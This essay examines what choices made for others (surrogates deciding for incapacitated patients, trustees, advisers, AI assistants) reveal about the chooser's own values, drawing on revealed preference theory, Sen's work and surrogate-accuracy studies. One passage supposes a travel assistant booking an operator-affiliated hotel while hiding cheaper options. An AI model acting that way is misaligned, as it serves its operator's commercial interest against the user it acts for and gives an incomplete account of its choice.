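# What choices made for other people reveal about the chooser's own values

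## Choosing for someone else: the roles, the rules and the question

Parents choose schools for their children, trustees invest money for beneficiaries, relatives consent to patients' operations, and software now books flights for account holders. Lawyers, doctors and economists have studied such choices mostly to find out whether they serve the person they are made for. The choices also raise a question about the chooser, because sometimes they show what the chooser values and sometimes only what the chooser thought the other person valued. In what follows, a *proxy* is a person or machine that chooses for someone else, and the *principal* is the person the proxy chooses for.

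Suppose a woman's father, a widower of 78, lies unconscious in hospital. He has advanced lung disease, and pneumonia has left him unable to breathe well enough on his own. The doctors can put a tube into his windpipe and connect him to a ventilator, which would breathe for him. He will probably die within days without it and may live for some weeks with it, though the doctors do not expect him to leave the hospital. He never wrote down what treatment he would want. A doctor asks the daughter, his only child, to decide.

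Her answer depends on several things, including her beliefs about what he wants. He may have watched his brother die on a ventilator and sworn never to go through the same thing, or he may have talked as if every extra day were worth having. If the subject never came up, she may be guessing from his temperament. These beliefs are her *model of the principal*, and they may be detailed, thin or wrong.

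She also has wishes of her own, of two kinds that are easy to confuse. She may know what she would want if she were in his place. As his daughter, she may also want more time with him, or an end to watching him struggle for air. Her *own disposition* is whatever she tends to favour apart from her beliefs about him.

The chooser also has a *mandate*, the rule she ought to follow in choosing. A doctor who asks "What would your father have said?" gives her a different task from one who asks "What do you think is best for him?", and she may answer the two questions differently without changing her mind about anything.

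Afterwards, she will have to live with the decision and get along with her relatives. Fear of blame, including self-blame, can push her towards whichever option is easiest to defend, even if neither she nor her father would otherwise have picked it. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (Braun, Naik and McCullough, 2009) describes a husband in a similar position. His wife had severe lung disease and cancer that had spread to her liver, and the couple had never talked about medical care. After ten days on a ventilator, she had suffered a heart attack, a small stroke and kidney failure. He asked the doctors to do everything while he came to terms with her death. Braun and colleagues think that a request like his may be a way of coping with the burden of deciding. If so, it is not evidence of what he values in medicine, or of what his wife valued.

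She can also make a mistake, which changes the choice without expressing anybody's preference. She may hear "unlikely to recover" as "certain not to", or forget a conversation that would have settled the matter. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, raise the possibility that relatives in real cases understand the medical facts less well than volunteers answering researchers' hypothetical questions, and reason less clearly under stress and sorrow. They did not measure this.

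### Who acts for others, and what binds them

In medicine, a proxy who decides for a patient unable to decide is called a *surrogate*. When the patient hasn't named one, most US states direct doctors to go down a fixed list of relationships. In Illinois, the *Health Care Surrogate Act*, as reproduced by the Illinois Guardianship and Advocacy Commission, puts a court-appointed guardian first, then the spouse, then any adult son or daughter. If several children disagree, the majority of those available prevails, unless the minority goes to court. The daughter in the case decides alone because her mother is dead, she has no siblings and no court has appointed a guardian. Her authority doesn't depend on evidence that she knows what her father would want.

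Doctors act as proxies too when they treat a patient who cannot consent and no one else has the authority to decide. A trustee manages property for beneficiaries. A financial adviser recommends investments to a client or buys them for the client. Some of these proxies are *fiduciaries*, bound by law or by their role to put the principal's interests first.

In its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, describes two duties that advisers owe their clients. The duty of care requires advice that is in the client's best interest, given the client's own objectives. An adviser who recommends a fund without looking at its fees breaches this duty, even if he gains nothing by it. The duty of loyalty forbids advisers to put their own interests ahead of the client's.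 They must either remove any conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent, so an adviser who researches a fund thoroughly but hides the commission it pays him breaches the duty of loyalty.

An adviser's duty of loyalty covers conflicts that might sway him "consciously or unconsciously". The SEC thus allows that an adviser's own interests may shape his advice without his noticing, in which case asking him about his motives would not reveal them.

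Not everyone who arranges something for another person is a fiduciary. In *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered car dealers who found loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders. According to the court's press summary, a fiduciary, such as a trustee or company director, has undertaken to act for another in circumstances that call for single-minded loyalty, to the exclusion of the fiduciary's own interests. The dealers were not fiduciaries, because any reasonable onlooker could see that they were trying to sell a car, and an offer to find a good deal is not an offer to act selflessly. This difference affects what a choice reveals about the chooser's values. If a dealer steers a customer towards a loan with a high commission, self-interest is the obvious explanation. If a trustee makes a choice that happens to suit the trustee,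 an onlooker first has to ask whether the trustee was keeping to the duty of loyalty, and the choice alone may not show that.

An AI assistant that acts for a user is the newest kind of proxy. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) describe systems that search booking sites, compare prices against a user's learned preferences and pay with stored card details. They explain that such a system is not a fiduciary under US law because the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. They propose that Congress place a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy these systems. They worry that a travel assistant might book an expensive hotel affiliated with its operator without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. The choice would then reflect the operator's commercial interest, not the user's or, in any ordinary sense, the software's.

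Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, raises a different difficulty, that instructions can leave much unsaid. He takes the case of a user who tells an assistant to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user has not said which platforms are acceptable, how often the assistant should report back, or whether it may hand part of the work to others, so the assistant has to settle these matters somehow. A *gap* is any matter that the principal's known preferences leave open. Human proxies face gaps too, like the daughter whose father never mentioned ventilators.

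Lawyers and economists usually call the proxy an "agent". Under the standard American definition, which Kolt quotes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent acts with the principal's assent and under the principal's control. An unconscious man can neither assent nor control anything. His daughter's position is less like an adviser's than it looks, because he cannot correct her.

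### Two rules that can require opposite choices

Medical ethics and law give surrogates two main rules. Under *substituted judgment*, they should choose what the patient would have chosen. Under the *best-interests standard*, they should choose what is best for the patient, even if the patient would have chosen differently.

The two standards often agree, but they can conflict. Suppose the father believed that life must be prolonged no matter what, and had told his daughter more than once that he would want a ventilator for as long as it kept him alive. The doctors expect the extra weeks to bring discomfort and sedation but no recovery. Substituted judgment requires her to accept the ventilator, but the best-interests standard requires her to refuse it if she weighs the burdens and benefits as the doctors do.

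The two rules can also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose his lungs had been healthy before the pneumonia, so that a few days on the ventilator would very probably return him to a life he enjoyed. Suppose also that he had always dreaded ventilators and had told her never to allow one. Substituted judgment then points to refusal and best interests to acceptance. Even if the daughter's affection and fears are the same in both cases, her choice will depend on which rule she follows.

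Illinois puts substituted judgment first. The Illinois General Assembly's *Private decision making process*, the part of the Health Care Surrogate Act on how surrogates decide, requires a daughter deciding for her father to conform as closely as possible to what he would have done or intended, based on evidence such as his religious and moral beliefs and his attitudes to suffering and death. If reasonable efforts don't reveal his wishes, she must decide according to his best interests "as determined by the surrogate decision maker". That phrase leaves room for her own values, because she has to weigh the value of a week of sedated life against its burdens without knowing what he would have wanted.

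The Illinois rule also limits when a surrogate may refuse life-sustaining treatment, which can include assisted ventilation. The patient must have a "qualifying condition", meaning a terminal illness, permanent unconsciousness, or an incurable condition that meets several further tests. In the version of the story where the father would recover, the daughter could not lawfully refuse such treatment for him, however often he had told her to. An onlooker who then saw the ventilator running would learn nothing about her preferences or his, because she had no choice to make.

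In England and Wales, anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests. Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires them to consider the person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, but the government's explanatory notes say that this is an objective test and not substituted judgment. The decision-maker must weigh all the relevant circumstances, and none has automatic priority, although the notes add that a well-considered written statement is likely to carry particular weight. A decision-maker can therefore take full account of the father's remarks and still decide against them. If the father had granted his daughter a lasting power of attorney covering medical treatment, a document that lets a chosen person decide later on, she would make the decision under the same test. Otherwise the treating doctor would normally decide, and must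 consult her where that is practicable and appropriate.

For life-sustaining treatment, the Act goes further and forbids the decision-maker to be motivated by a desire to bring about the person's death. The government interprets this to mean that the decision-maker's own feelings about the patient, and wishes for him, must not affect the assessment. People may or may not be able to set these aside on instruction, and the Act does not require proof that they have. Outside the courts, a decision-maker who has followed the required steps complies if she reasonably believes that the decision is in the person's best interests.

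### Reading preferences off choices

Economists have a standard method for inferring preferences from choices, called *revealed preference*. It goes back to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in the 1930s to study consumers through what they buy, without speculating about their states of mind. If a shopper takes an apple when she could have had a pear for the same price, the economist infers that she prefers the apple.

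We can learn little from one choice, so the method is to look for a pattern across many. Suppose the daughter had three options: the ventilator; a tight-fitting mask that pushes air into the lungs without a tube; and comfort care, meaning drugs to ease breathlessness and no machine. Suppose too that someone could record what she would choose from each of the four menus that offer a real choice, which are the three pairs and the full set. She picks comfort care whenever it is offered, and the mask over the ventilator when it is not.

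Those choices are consistent because they all fit a single ranking, with comfort care first, the mask second and the ventilator third. If we assign 3 to comfort care, 2 to the mask and 1 to the ventilator, she picks the option with the highest number from every menu. Such a list of numbers is a *utility function*, and economists would say that she chooses *as if* she were maximising it. The numbers only summarise her choices; she need not have them in her head or calculate anything. The numbers 100, 50 and 7 would work equally well, since only the order counts in this example.

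Some sets of choices fit no ranking. Suppose she picked comfort care over the mask and the mask over the ventilator, but the ventilator over comfort care. Comfort care would then need a higher number than the mask, the mask a higher number than the ventilator, and the ventilator a higher number than comfort care, which is impossible. No ranking could account for her choices either if she took comfort care when offered only that and the mask, but took the mask when the ventilator was added. Her answers to the four menus can combine in 24 ways, and only six fit a strict ranking, so a person who chooses consistently has shown something definite.

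Her choices do not show whose ranking they reflect. A daughter who follows her own taste in every choice could produce the pattern above, and so could one who would want the ventilator for herself but passes on her father's preference for comfort care. An economist can infer from consistent choices that they fit a utility function, but not whether that function describes her preferences, his, or her idea of what is good for him.

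In the hospital, moreover, a surrogate chooses only once, probably between the ventilator and comfort care, rather than from four menus. Refusing the ventilator is compatible with three of the six rankings, and she could have reached that choice in several ways. Braun and colleagues give the example of a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a progressive disease of the nerves that control the muscles, who had said for years that he never wanted a ventilator. When he became delirious, his wife told the physician that she was carrying out his wishes. They argue that she only reported his decision and made none herself. She could have said the same thing even if she had privately hoped for another month with him.

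The daughter might be reporting what her father would want, though a sincere report can still be wrong. In the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed, surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time. If she had no idea of his wishes, she might have assumed that he would want what she would want, which is *projection*. Or she might be applying the best-interests standard and judging that weeks on a machine would do him more harm than good, in which case the refusal would reflect her own view of a good death. She might also be refusing because she misunderstood his prognosis. The wish to escape a painful decision fits less well, since Braun and colleagues describe continued treatment as the usual default, and a refusal goes against it. If she refuses the ventilator, what has an onlooker learned about her, and what about him?

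## Whose preferences a proxy's choices express

An onlooker who sees the daughter refuse the ventilator might conclude that she herself prefers comfort care. When an onlooker applies this reasoning to a whole pattern of choices, it has three premises:

1. Her choices are consistent.
2. A utility function can represent any consistent set of choices.
3. That function describes the values of the person who made the choices.

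Suppose again that someone could record what she would pick from each of the four menus of ventilator, mask and comfort care. Premise 1 would then be easy to check, but a proxy can fail it without being confused herself. If her father preferred the ventilator to the mask, the mask to comfort care, and comfort care to the ventilator, and she followed his wishes faithfully, her choices would be inconsistent because his preferences were.

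Premise 2 is true for any finite list of options, since the onlooker can number the options in the order of the ranking that fits her choices. Infinite lists require extra conditions, but a hospital offers a finite number of treatments.

The problem is in premise 3. Suppose the daughter's ranking of the treatments for herself is the reverse of her father's. If she were the patient, she would want the ventilator most and comfort care least. He has told her that he wants comfort care most and the ventilator least. She applies substituted judgment, so she picks from every menu what he would have picked. The utility function that the onlooker writes down is therefore her father's, and it ranks the treatments in the opposite order to hers.

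We can confirm whose preferences the proxy's choices express by varying her ranking and his separately. Each has six possible rankings, so there are 36 ways to pair one of hers with one of his. If she knows his ranking and always follows it, the 36 pairs produce only six patterns of choice, one for each of his rankings. Her pattern of choices therefore depends only on his ranking.

Premise 3 would be true of a daughter who ignored her father and followed her own taste. It is only partly true of a daughter who applies the best-interests standard. Her choices follow her own judgement of what is good for him, which draws on her values but need not match what she would want for herself. For example, she might want to spare her father a machine at 78 that she would accept for herself at 50.

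Some economists would say that they never needed premise 3, because they make only the "as if" claim. The loyal daughter does choose as if she were maximising her father's utility function, and this description predicts what she will pick for him if the doctors come back tomorrow with fewer options. But it would predict her choices equally well if she were following written instructions he had left. Since the "as if" claim doesn't describe her own values, an economist who wants to describe them has to defend premise 3 on other grounds.

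### When it matters who does the choosing

Choices can mislead an onlooker about the chooser's tastes even when nobody else's wishes are at stake. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave two examples that have become standard. In one, you can see which chair at a garden party is the most comfortable, and you would be delighted if the host led you to it, but you won't dash for it, so you sit in a worse one. In the other, you like mangoes better than apples but won't take the last mango from the basket, though you would be pleased if someone pressed it on you.

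In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) explains why you may like sitting in the good chair if your host put you there but dislike it if you got there first. He distinguishes the *culmination outcome*, the end state (here, who sits in which chair), from the *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes how that state came about, and in particular who did the choosing. The culmination outcome is the same in both cases, but the comprehensive outcome differs.

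To allow for this, Sen makes a person's preference conditional on who chooses and on the menu. We can write R(i; j, S) for person i's ranking when person j chooses from the menu S. At the garden party, the comfortable chair comes first in R(you; host, S) and lower in R(you; you, S). Your ranking of the same chairs depends on who is choosing, which is called *chooser dependence*.

The menu can matter in a similar way. Suppose a basket holds one mango and one apple, and you take the apple because the mango is the last one. If the basket also held a second mango, you would take the first mango. No single ranking of the three fruits fits both choices, because they put the apple and the first mango in opposite orders. The conflict disappears if we describe the options as "taking the last mango" and "taking a mango and leaving one". Sen thinks people who choose this way are still maximising something,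 provided the theory describes the outcomes fully enough, but that economists have to modify the regularities that standard models expect in people's choices.

He lists four reasons why the act of choosing might matter to someone at the garden party. She may want a reputation for being considerate because it will benefit her later. She may think it morally wrong to grab the best seat. She may expect the other guests' looks to make her feel bad if she rushes for the chair, which would spoil the comfort of sitting in it. Or she may be following a rule of good manners without thinking about ethics, reputation or her own comfort.

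Sen's guests are choosing for themselves, but the same thing can happen in a hospital. A daughter may hope that the doctors will decide against a ventilator for her parent, yet be unable to refuse it herself. All four explanations can apply to her. She may fear what her aunts will think, believe that a child must never be the one to let a parent die, know that she would torment herself afterwards, or simply do what families she knows have always done. If she asks for the ventilator, the onlooker will record a preference for it, although she would have been relieved if someone else had turned it down.

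Sen raises another difficulty, *decisional inescapability*, which is that a person may have to choose before she has made up her mind. He illustrates it with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Even if the donkey can't rank the haystacks, it should eat from one of them, since either is better than starving. Sen therefore calls a choice *optimal* if it is at least as good as every alternative and *maximal* if no alternative is better. Someone who can't compare two options can make a maximal choice between them without judging either to be as good as the other.

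Surrogates often have to choose between options they cannot rank. A daughter may be unable to weigh another fortnight with her father against a fortnight of tubes and sedation, but the doctor needs an answer tonight. If she then refuses the ventilator, an onlooker can infer only that she did not judge it better than comfort care. The usual inference is that she judged comfort care at least as good, but she never reached that conclusion.

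### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) distinguishes two ways of taking someone else into account, *sympathy* and *commitment*. A person acts from sympathy when concern for others directly affects her own welfare. If hearing about torture makes you sick, that is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Sen characterises commitment in terms of a person choosing an act that she expects to leave her with less welfare than another act open to her.

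A daughter who refuses a ventilator for her father because she can't bear to watch him fight for breath acts from sympathy. Another daughter acts from commitment if she would be happier with her father alive for two more weeks, even on a machine, and refuses only because he asked her to. The hospital will record the same refusal in both cases.

Sen called behaviour based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because the sympathetic person is pained by the other's pain and helps herself by relieving it. Peacock (2019) argues in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that a person who expects to feel better after helping may not be helping *in order to* feel better. The first daughter will be relieved when her father is no longer struggling, but relief may be a side effect of what she is trying to do for him. Peacock also points out that Sen's sympathy links one person's welfare to another's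 actual welfare, so a false belief about the other person is not enough. If the father is so deeply sedated that he feels nothing, and his daughter refuses the machine because of pain she wrongly imagines, her distress doesn't strictly count as sympathy, and her choice reveals something about her beliefs.

Sen illustrates the distinction between sympathy and commitment with a story of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells B to choose, and B takes the large one. A complains that this was unfair, but says he would have taken the small one if he had gone first. B replies that A has no reason to complain, since he got the small one. According to Sen, A would have lost nothing if he had been willing to take the small apple out of sympathy, because he would have enjoyed B's pleasure in the large one. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment. The story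 is another example of chooser dependence, since A would have accepted the small apple by his own choice but resents it as the result of B's. Peacock, in the *Introduction* to his book on Sen, finds that the example leaves much unclear, and A may only have been annoyed at B's manners.

The welfare test for commitment also runs into difficulty when the dutiful choice is the pleasant one. A daughter might be determined to follow her father's wishes whatever they are, and she might also find that following them spares her pain. Peacock argues that we should distinguish commitment from sympathy by the person's reason for acting, whatever welfare she expects. That seems right for proxies, but an onlooker would need to know the daughter's reasons and can see only her choices.

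Sen later made a bolder claim in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005). He credits the economist Gary Becker and others with broadening the idea of self-interest, but says they still equate rationality with pursuing it. He argues that a person can reasonably pursue other objectives, and can even follow rules that go beyond pursuing her own goals, selfish or unselfish. The loyal proxy seems to be a clear example, because she does what her father wanted although keeping him off the ventilator was never a goal of hers.

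The philosopher Philip Pettit objected in 2005 that it is mysterious how someone could act rationally for a goal that is not hers at all, because having a goal of one's own is part of what it is to act. He accepts that people change their goals out of regard for others. The *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) contains one answer, which is that this kind of objection works only for individual goals. People also have shared goals, which do not break down into a goal for each of them. That may be true of a couple who have decided together how they want to die, but it isn't true of a lawyer and the client she dislikes.

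Premise 3 fails whether Pettit or Sen is right. On Pettit's account, the daughter's own goal is that her father's wishes be carried out. On Sen's account, she is following a rule. Either way, the onlooker was wrong to suppose that she ranks comfort care above the ventilator for its own sake.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman made a different criticism, about the word "preference". On Sen's account, a committed person can choose *against* her preferences. Hausman thinks economists would do better to use the word for a person's ranking of her options after she has considered everything that matters to her, including her duties. On Hausman's definition, commitment helps shape preferences, and the daughter who honours her father's request prefers to honour it. He does not think that choices alone reveal preferences, because choices also depend on beliefs, but his definition offers a way to rescue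 premise 3.

### The reply that she prefers to serve

A defender of revealed preference can argue that the daughter acted on her own preferences. Nobody forced her to follow her father's wishes, and the doctors would have connected the ventilator if she had asked. She wanted more time with him and still refused it, so doing as he wished must have mattered more to her. The onlooker's only mistake was to describe her options too narrowly, as treatments. Her real options were "my father gets what he wanted" and "I get two more weeks against his wishes", and she prefers the first, all things considered. Described this way, her choices fit a ranking of her own.

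This reply is better than it may sound. It follows Sen's own advice to describe outcomes comprehensively. It also gives an observer something to measure, because the more the daughter gives up to do as her father wished, the more weight she must put on doing so. And it fits the way people talk, since a woman who says "I'd have loved to keep him, but I wanted to do right by him" is reporting two preferences and which was stronger.

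Sen anticipated this argument. He complained that if whatever a person chooses counts as what she prefers, then an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant will all appear to be maximising their own utility, and only inconsistency could show otherwise. He did not dispute that choice can weigh everything together. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes him calling choice "a compromise among a variety of considerations", of which personal welfare may be only one. But he objected that a single ranking hides the considerations behind the compromise. Three proxies whose work differs from the daughter's help show how much this matters.

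Suppose a public defender, whom the state pays to represent people who can't afford a lawyer, is convinced that her client committed a burglary and thinks burglars belong in prison. Because the police searched his flat without a warrant, she persuades the judge to exclude the stolen goods from evidence, and he goes free. Nobody who understands her job would infer that she likes to see burglars go free. A proponent of revealed preference can say instead that she prefers to give her clients the best defence she can, which is surely true but doesn't explain why. She may believe that everyone deserves an advocate, love winning, fear a complaint to the bar, or follow the habits of her office. These motives closely resemble Sen's four explanations, and each would make her a very different kind of person. Her decision to become a defender may reveal more about her values than anything she does in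 court, though she could have chosen the job for the salary.

The executor of a will has less freedom. Suppose a woman leaves $200,000 to a society that restores old trams, and nothing to her nephew, who can't afford his nursing course. Her executor thinks this is foolish and would have given the nephew every cent, but she pays the society. On the reply, she prefers carrying out the will to helping the nephew. But giving him the money would have been illegal, and she would probably have had to repay it, so her choice may show only that she would rather not be sued. A proxy's choice clearly shows a preference for serving someone else only if the proxy could have chosen otherwise without severe consequences. The same payment by an executor who loved trams would not be evidence of loyalty either, since she would have wanted to make it anyway.

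The hardest case for the reply is a proxy who switches between principals. For example, a court might appoint a professional guardian to decide for patients who have no family. In the morning she refuses a ventilator for Mr Adams, who would have wanted comfort care. In the afternoon she accepts one for Mrs Brown, who has the same illness and prognosis but would have wanted to live as long as possible. If we describe the outcomes as treatments, she has preferred comfort care to the ventilator and the ventilator to comfort care within a few hours. Premise 1 fails, and no utility function over treatments fits her choices.

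The claim that the proxy prefers to serve her patients' wishes can be tested. Comfort care for Mr Adams and comfort care for Mrs Brown are different outcomes, and in both cases she chose what the patient would have wanted. A ranking that puts what the patient wanted above what the patient did not want fits all her choices that day. It also predicts that she will choose what tomorrow's patient wants. If she then accepted the ventilator for a patient who had dreaded it, we would have to revise our account of her.

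Still, all the detail in that prediction comes from the patients. The guardian contributes only a disposition to follow their wishes. We can't infer from it what she would choose if she fell ill herself, how she would vote on public funding for intensive care, or what she will do for a patient who has left no trace of his wishes. The same problem arises with the bookings made by a software assistant that serves thousands of account holders, whether or not software can have preferences of its own.

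Redescribing outcomes creates a problem of its own, because with enough ingenuity we can make anyone's choices consistent. If a woman's choices are circular, we could say that she distinguishes "comfort care when the alternative was a mask" from "comfort care when the alternative was a ventilator", and then none of her choices conflict. To prevent this, we have to allow only distinctions that matter to the chooser. It plainly matters to the guardian whose treatment it is, but we know that from understanding her job and her reasons, and revealed preference was appealing because we could leave reasons out.

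If a shopper takes an apple over a pear, we expect her to do the same in another shop, at a friend's house, and when packing her own lunch. Manners may sometimes interfere, as when only one mango is left, but she mostly has a ranking of fruit that holds across settings, and people usually mean this kind of ranking when they speak of someone's values. We can still say that a loyal proxy's choices are her own and reveal a preference, but only if we give up the idea that the preference is a ranking of outcomes that holds across settings. A daughter who refuses the ventilator out of loyalty has shown what she will do for her father, and we would be guessing if we inferred from it what she wants for herself.

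The argument so far has assumed that the loyal proxy knows her principal's ranking, which few real proxies do. A real daughter has to rely on what she believes her father prefers. If those beliefs are wrong and she follows them faithfully through all four menus, an onlooker will recover a utility function that represents the preferences she attributes to him, rather than his or her own.

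## How well surrogates predict patients' wishes

Nobody can check a daughter's beliefs about her father's wishes once he is unconscious, so researchers study people who can still answer for themselves. They recruit pairs of a patient and the person who would decide for him, and describe illnesses the patient might one day have. For each illness, the patient says which treatments he would want, and the surrogate separately predicts his answers. The researchers then count how often the two match.

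Shalowitz and colleagues quote a typical scenario. A stroke has left you in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks you are unlikely to wake up. Would you have wanted the doctor to try to revive you if your heart stopped? If a father answers no and his daughter predicted he would say yes, the researchers count her prediction as an error.

One objection to these studies is that nobody has to live with the answers. Shalowitz and colleagues agree that it would be better to compare surrogates' real decisions with what the patients wanted at the time, but patients who can't decide for themselves can't say what they want either. A daughter making a real decision may reason less clearly under stress than a volunteer filling in a questionnaire, but she can also question the doctors, talk to relatives and perhaps sleep on it. Nobody knows whether these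 differences make real surrogates more or less accurate overall.

### Wrong one time in three

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), an earlier review by the same authors, found that surrogates predict patients' wishes correctly about 68% of the time. It covered 16 studies of this design, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. When the choice is simply to accept or refuse a treatment, random guessing would be right half the time.

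Accuracy varied with the scenario. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, a paper on a randomised trial, reports the review's finding that surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 79% of the time for the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time for dementia. The dementia figure is little better than chance, and dementia is one of the conditions most likely to leave the decision to the family.

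In the review, surrogates chosen by patients predicted their wishes no more accurately than those the law would have appointed. Moorman, Hauser and Carr (2007), in *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?*, suggest this may be because people appoint surrogates for different purposes. Some want a person who will follow their instructions exactly, and others want someone to relieve them of the decisions. Patients in the second group have no particular reason to choose the person who would best predict their wishes.

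Surrogates who had already talked to the patient about treatment were also no more accurate. This is the review's most surprising result, and later evidence on it is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) covers 34 articles published up to the end of 2022. In the studies that reported a percentage, accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%, so the typical result had hardly changed since 2006. But it also lists a 1998 study of 300 pairs in which the odds of a correct prediction were nearly twice as high when the patient had spoken to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care.

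People who have such conversations may differ in other ways from people who don't, for example by being closer. Random assignment deals with this problem. Moorman and colleagues cite an experiment by Ditto and colleagues (2001) in which surrogates who had a discussion with the patient did no better than those who did not. They also cite a successful trial in which a health care provider led the conversation with patients about to have major surgery. Perhaps a conversation helps when it deals with an imminent decision and someone present knows what to ask. A daughter whose father once said that he "wouldn't want to be a vegetable" learns very little from that about whether he would want three weeks on a ventilator.

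Discussing a patient's wishes seems to make surrogates feel more certain. Clayton and colleagues summarise another analysis of 2,750 couples, which found that people were less likely to be unsure of their spouse's wishes if the spouse had discussed them with somebody, but no less likely to be wrong.

Patients also change their minds. Moorman and colleagues cite research in which a quarter of the participants changed their preferences about life-sustaining treatment within two years. Some of the others changed their minds after a year and then changed back. As older people become sicker, they tend to shift from treatments that lengthen life towards treatments that make it more comfortable. A daughter could therefore remember perfectly what her father told her and still be wrong about what he wants now.

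Patients' changes of mind weaken the idea that each patient has a settled wish for the surrogate to discover, but they don't explain all of the surrogates' errors. In a study where the patient and the surrogate answer at about the same time, the patient can't have changed his mind in between. His earlier changes matter only because they put the surrogate's information out of date.

### Agreement without knowledge

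A high rate of agreement doesn't always mean that surrogates know much about patients. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports on 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who were asked about a drug that dissolves blood clots. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice between the drug and no treatment 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and 195 of the surrogates predicted that their patient would. If each surrogate's prediction had been compared with the answer of a randomly chosen patient, the two would still have agreed about 95% of the time.

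Statisticians allow for this with a measure called *kappa*, which divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here the surrogates improved on chance by a little under 1 percentage point, when they could have improved by nearly 5, so kappa was 0.18. In a scenario about joining a clinical trial, kappa was -0.02, slightly worse than chance. Kappa is a harsh test when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because a few pairs then determine the result. Still, the 96% agreement doesn't show that the surrogates knew the patients as individuals.

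The Wisconsin study by Moorman and colleagues shows the same thing on a much larger scale. It used a long-running survey of people who graduated from high school in Wisconsin in 1957 and were about 65 when surveyed in 2004. In 2,750 married couples, the graduate and the spouse each said whether they would want to continue all treatment or stop everything that prolonged life if they had a serious illness with very low chances of survival. In one scenario, the patient's mind was intact but the pain was severe and constant. In the other, there was little pain, but the patient had limited ability to speak, walk or recognise people. The graduates also predicted their spouses' answers.

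The graduates correctly predicted their spouses' wishes 74.1% of the time in the scenario about pain and 87.0% of the time in the scenario about mental impairment. Because most people in the survey wanted treatment to stop, chance alone would have made the graduates right 68.8% and 85.5% of the time. Someone who had answered "stop" for every spouse would have done better than the graduates in both scenarios. The graduates were healthier than the patients in most other studies, and had joined the survey without knowing that it would ask about dying.

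In the same data, both partners wanted the same thing for themselves in 70.8% of couples in the scenario about pain and 87.1% in the scenario about mental impairment. The graduates would have scored roughly these percentages by predicting that their spouses wanted what they wanted themselves. Anything else they knew about their spouses improved their accuracy by about three percentage points in the scenario about pain and not at all in the other.

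### Guessing from oneself

Several research teams have looked for projection, in which surrogates predict that patients want what they themselves would want. Fagerlin and colleagues (2001) studied 60 students, each with a parent, and then 361 outpatients with their surrogates. Moorman and colleagues cite this work and two other studies as finding that surrogates' own preferences explain more of the variation in their predictions than the patients' actual preferences do.

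The Wisconsin data show a similar pattern. Because any one answer contains some error, Moorman and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each person's underlying preference from what their answers to the two scenarios had in common. The graduates' underlying preferences correlated at 0.85 with what they said they wanted for themselves and nearly as strongly, at 0.74, with what they said their spouses wanted. The graduates' predictions also depended more on their own preferences than on their spouses'.

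The pattern of projection was the same for husbands and wives, and for graduates with a healthy or a seriously ill spouse. It was also the same whether or not the spouse had discussed treatment with the graduate or given the graduate legal authority to decide.

Moorman and colleagues can't tell from these data why the graduates relied on their own preferences. A wife may find it hard to imagine wanting anything else, or she may have concluded over forty years that she and her husband think alike, and the survey would record the same answer in both cases. In the second case, her own preference is part of her evidence about his, and could be quite good evidence.

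### Deciding against one's own prediction

In all of these studies surrogates predict what a patient would want, but in a hospital they have to decide. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) criticizes this whole design and compares it to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which couples guessed each other's answers. It argues that researchers who treat surrogacy as a matter of accuracy assume that patients have stable preferences that someone could know. They also assume that surrogates have accurate information, try to apply substituted judgment, and have no stake in the outcome.

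Evidence that patients change their minds already counts against one of these assumptions. To test the last two, researchers have to ask each surrogate both what the patient would choose and what the surrogate would choose for the patient.

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, studied 153 people in Britain who were in romantic relationships. Each participant read about a life-threatening illness and a burdensome treatment that would take weeks or months. Without the treatment, the patient would die. If it worked, the patient would recover completely. If it failed, the patient would survive but be bedbound in one scenario and unaware in the other. The chance of success fell in steps from 90% to 10%, and participants said at each step whether they would accept the treatment. This gave each person's threshold,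 the chance of success at which they switched from accepting to refusing.

Participants set a threshold for accepting treatment three times, in random order: for themselves, for their partner, and as a prediction of what their partner would choose. Their predictions differed from their own choices by an average of 1.9 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. When they decided for their partner, however, their threshold was 4.8 points lower than the one they had predicted the partner would set, so on average they chose more treatment for their partners than they believed their partners wanted.

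That difference is an *override*, a choice that a proxy makes against what it believes the principal wants. It was small. Batteux and colleagues found that participants' choices for their partners depended on both their predictions and their own choices for themselves, but more on their predictions. If two participants had the same threshold for themselves, but one predicted a threshold 10 points higher for the partner, the threshold that participant chose for the partner was typically 7 points higher. If they made the same prediction but their own thresholds differed by 10 points, their choices for the partner differed by about 3.

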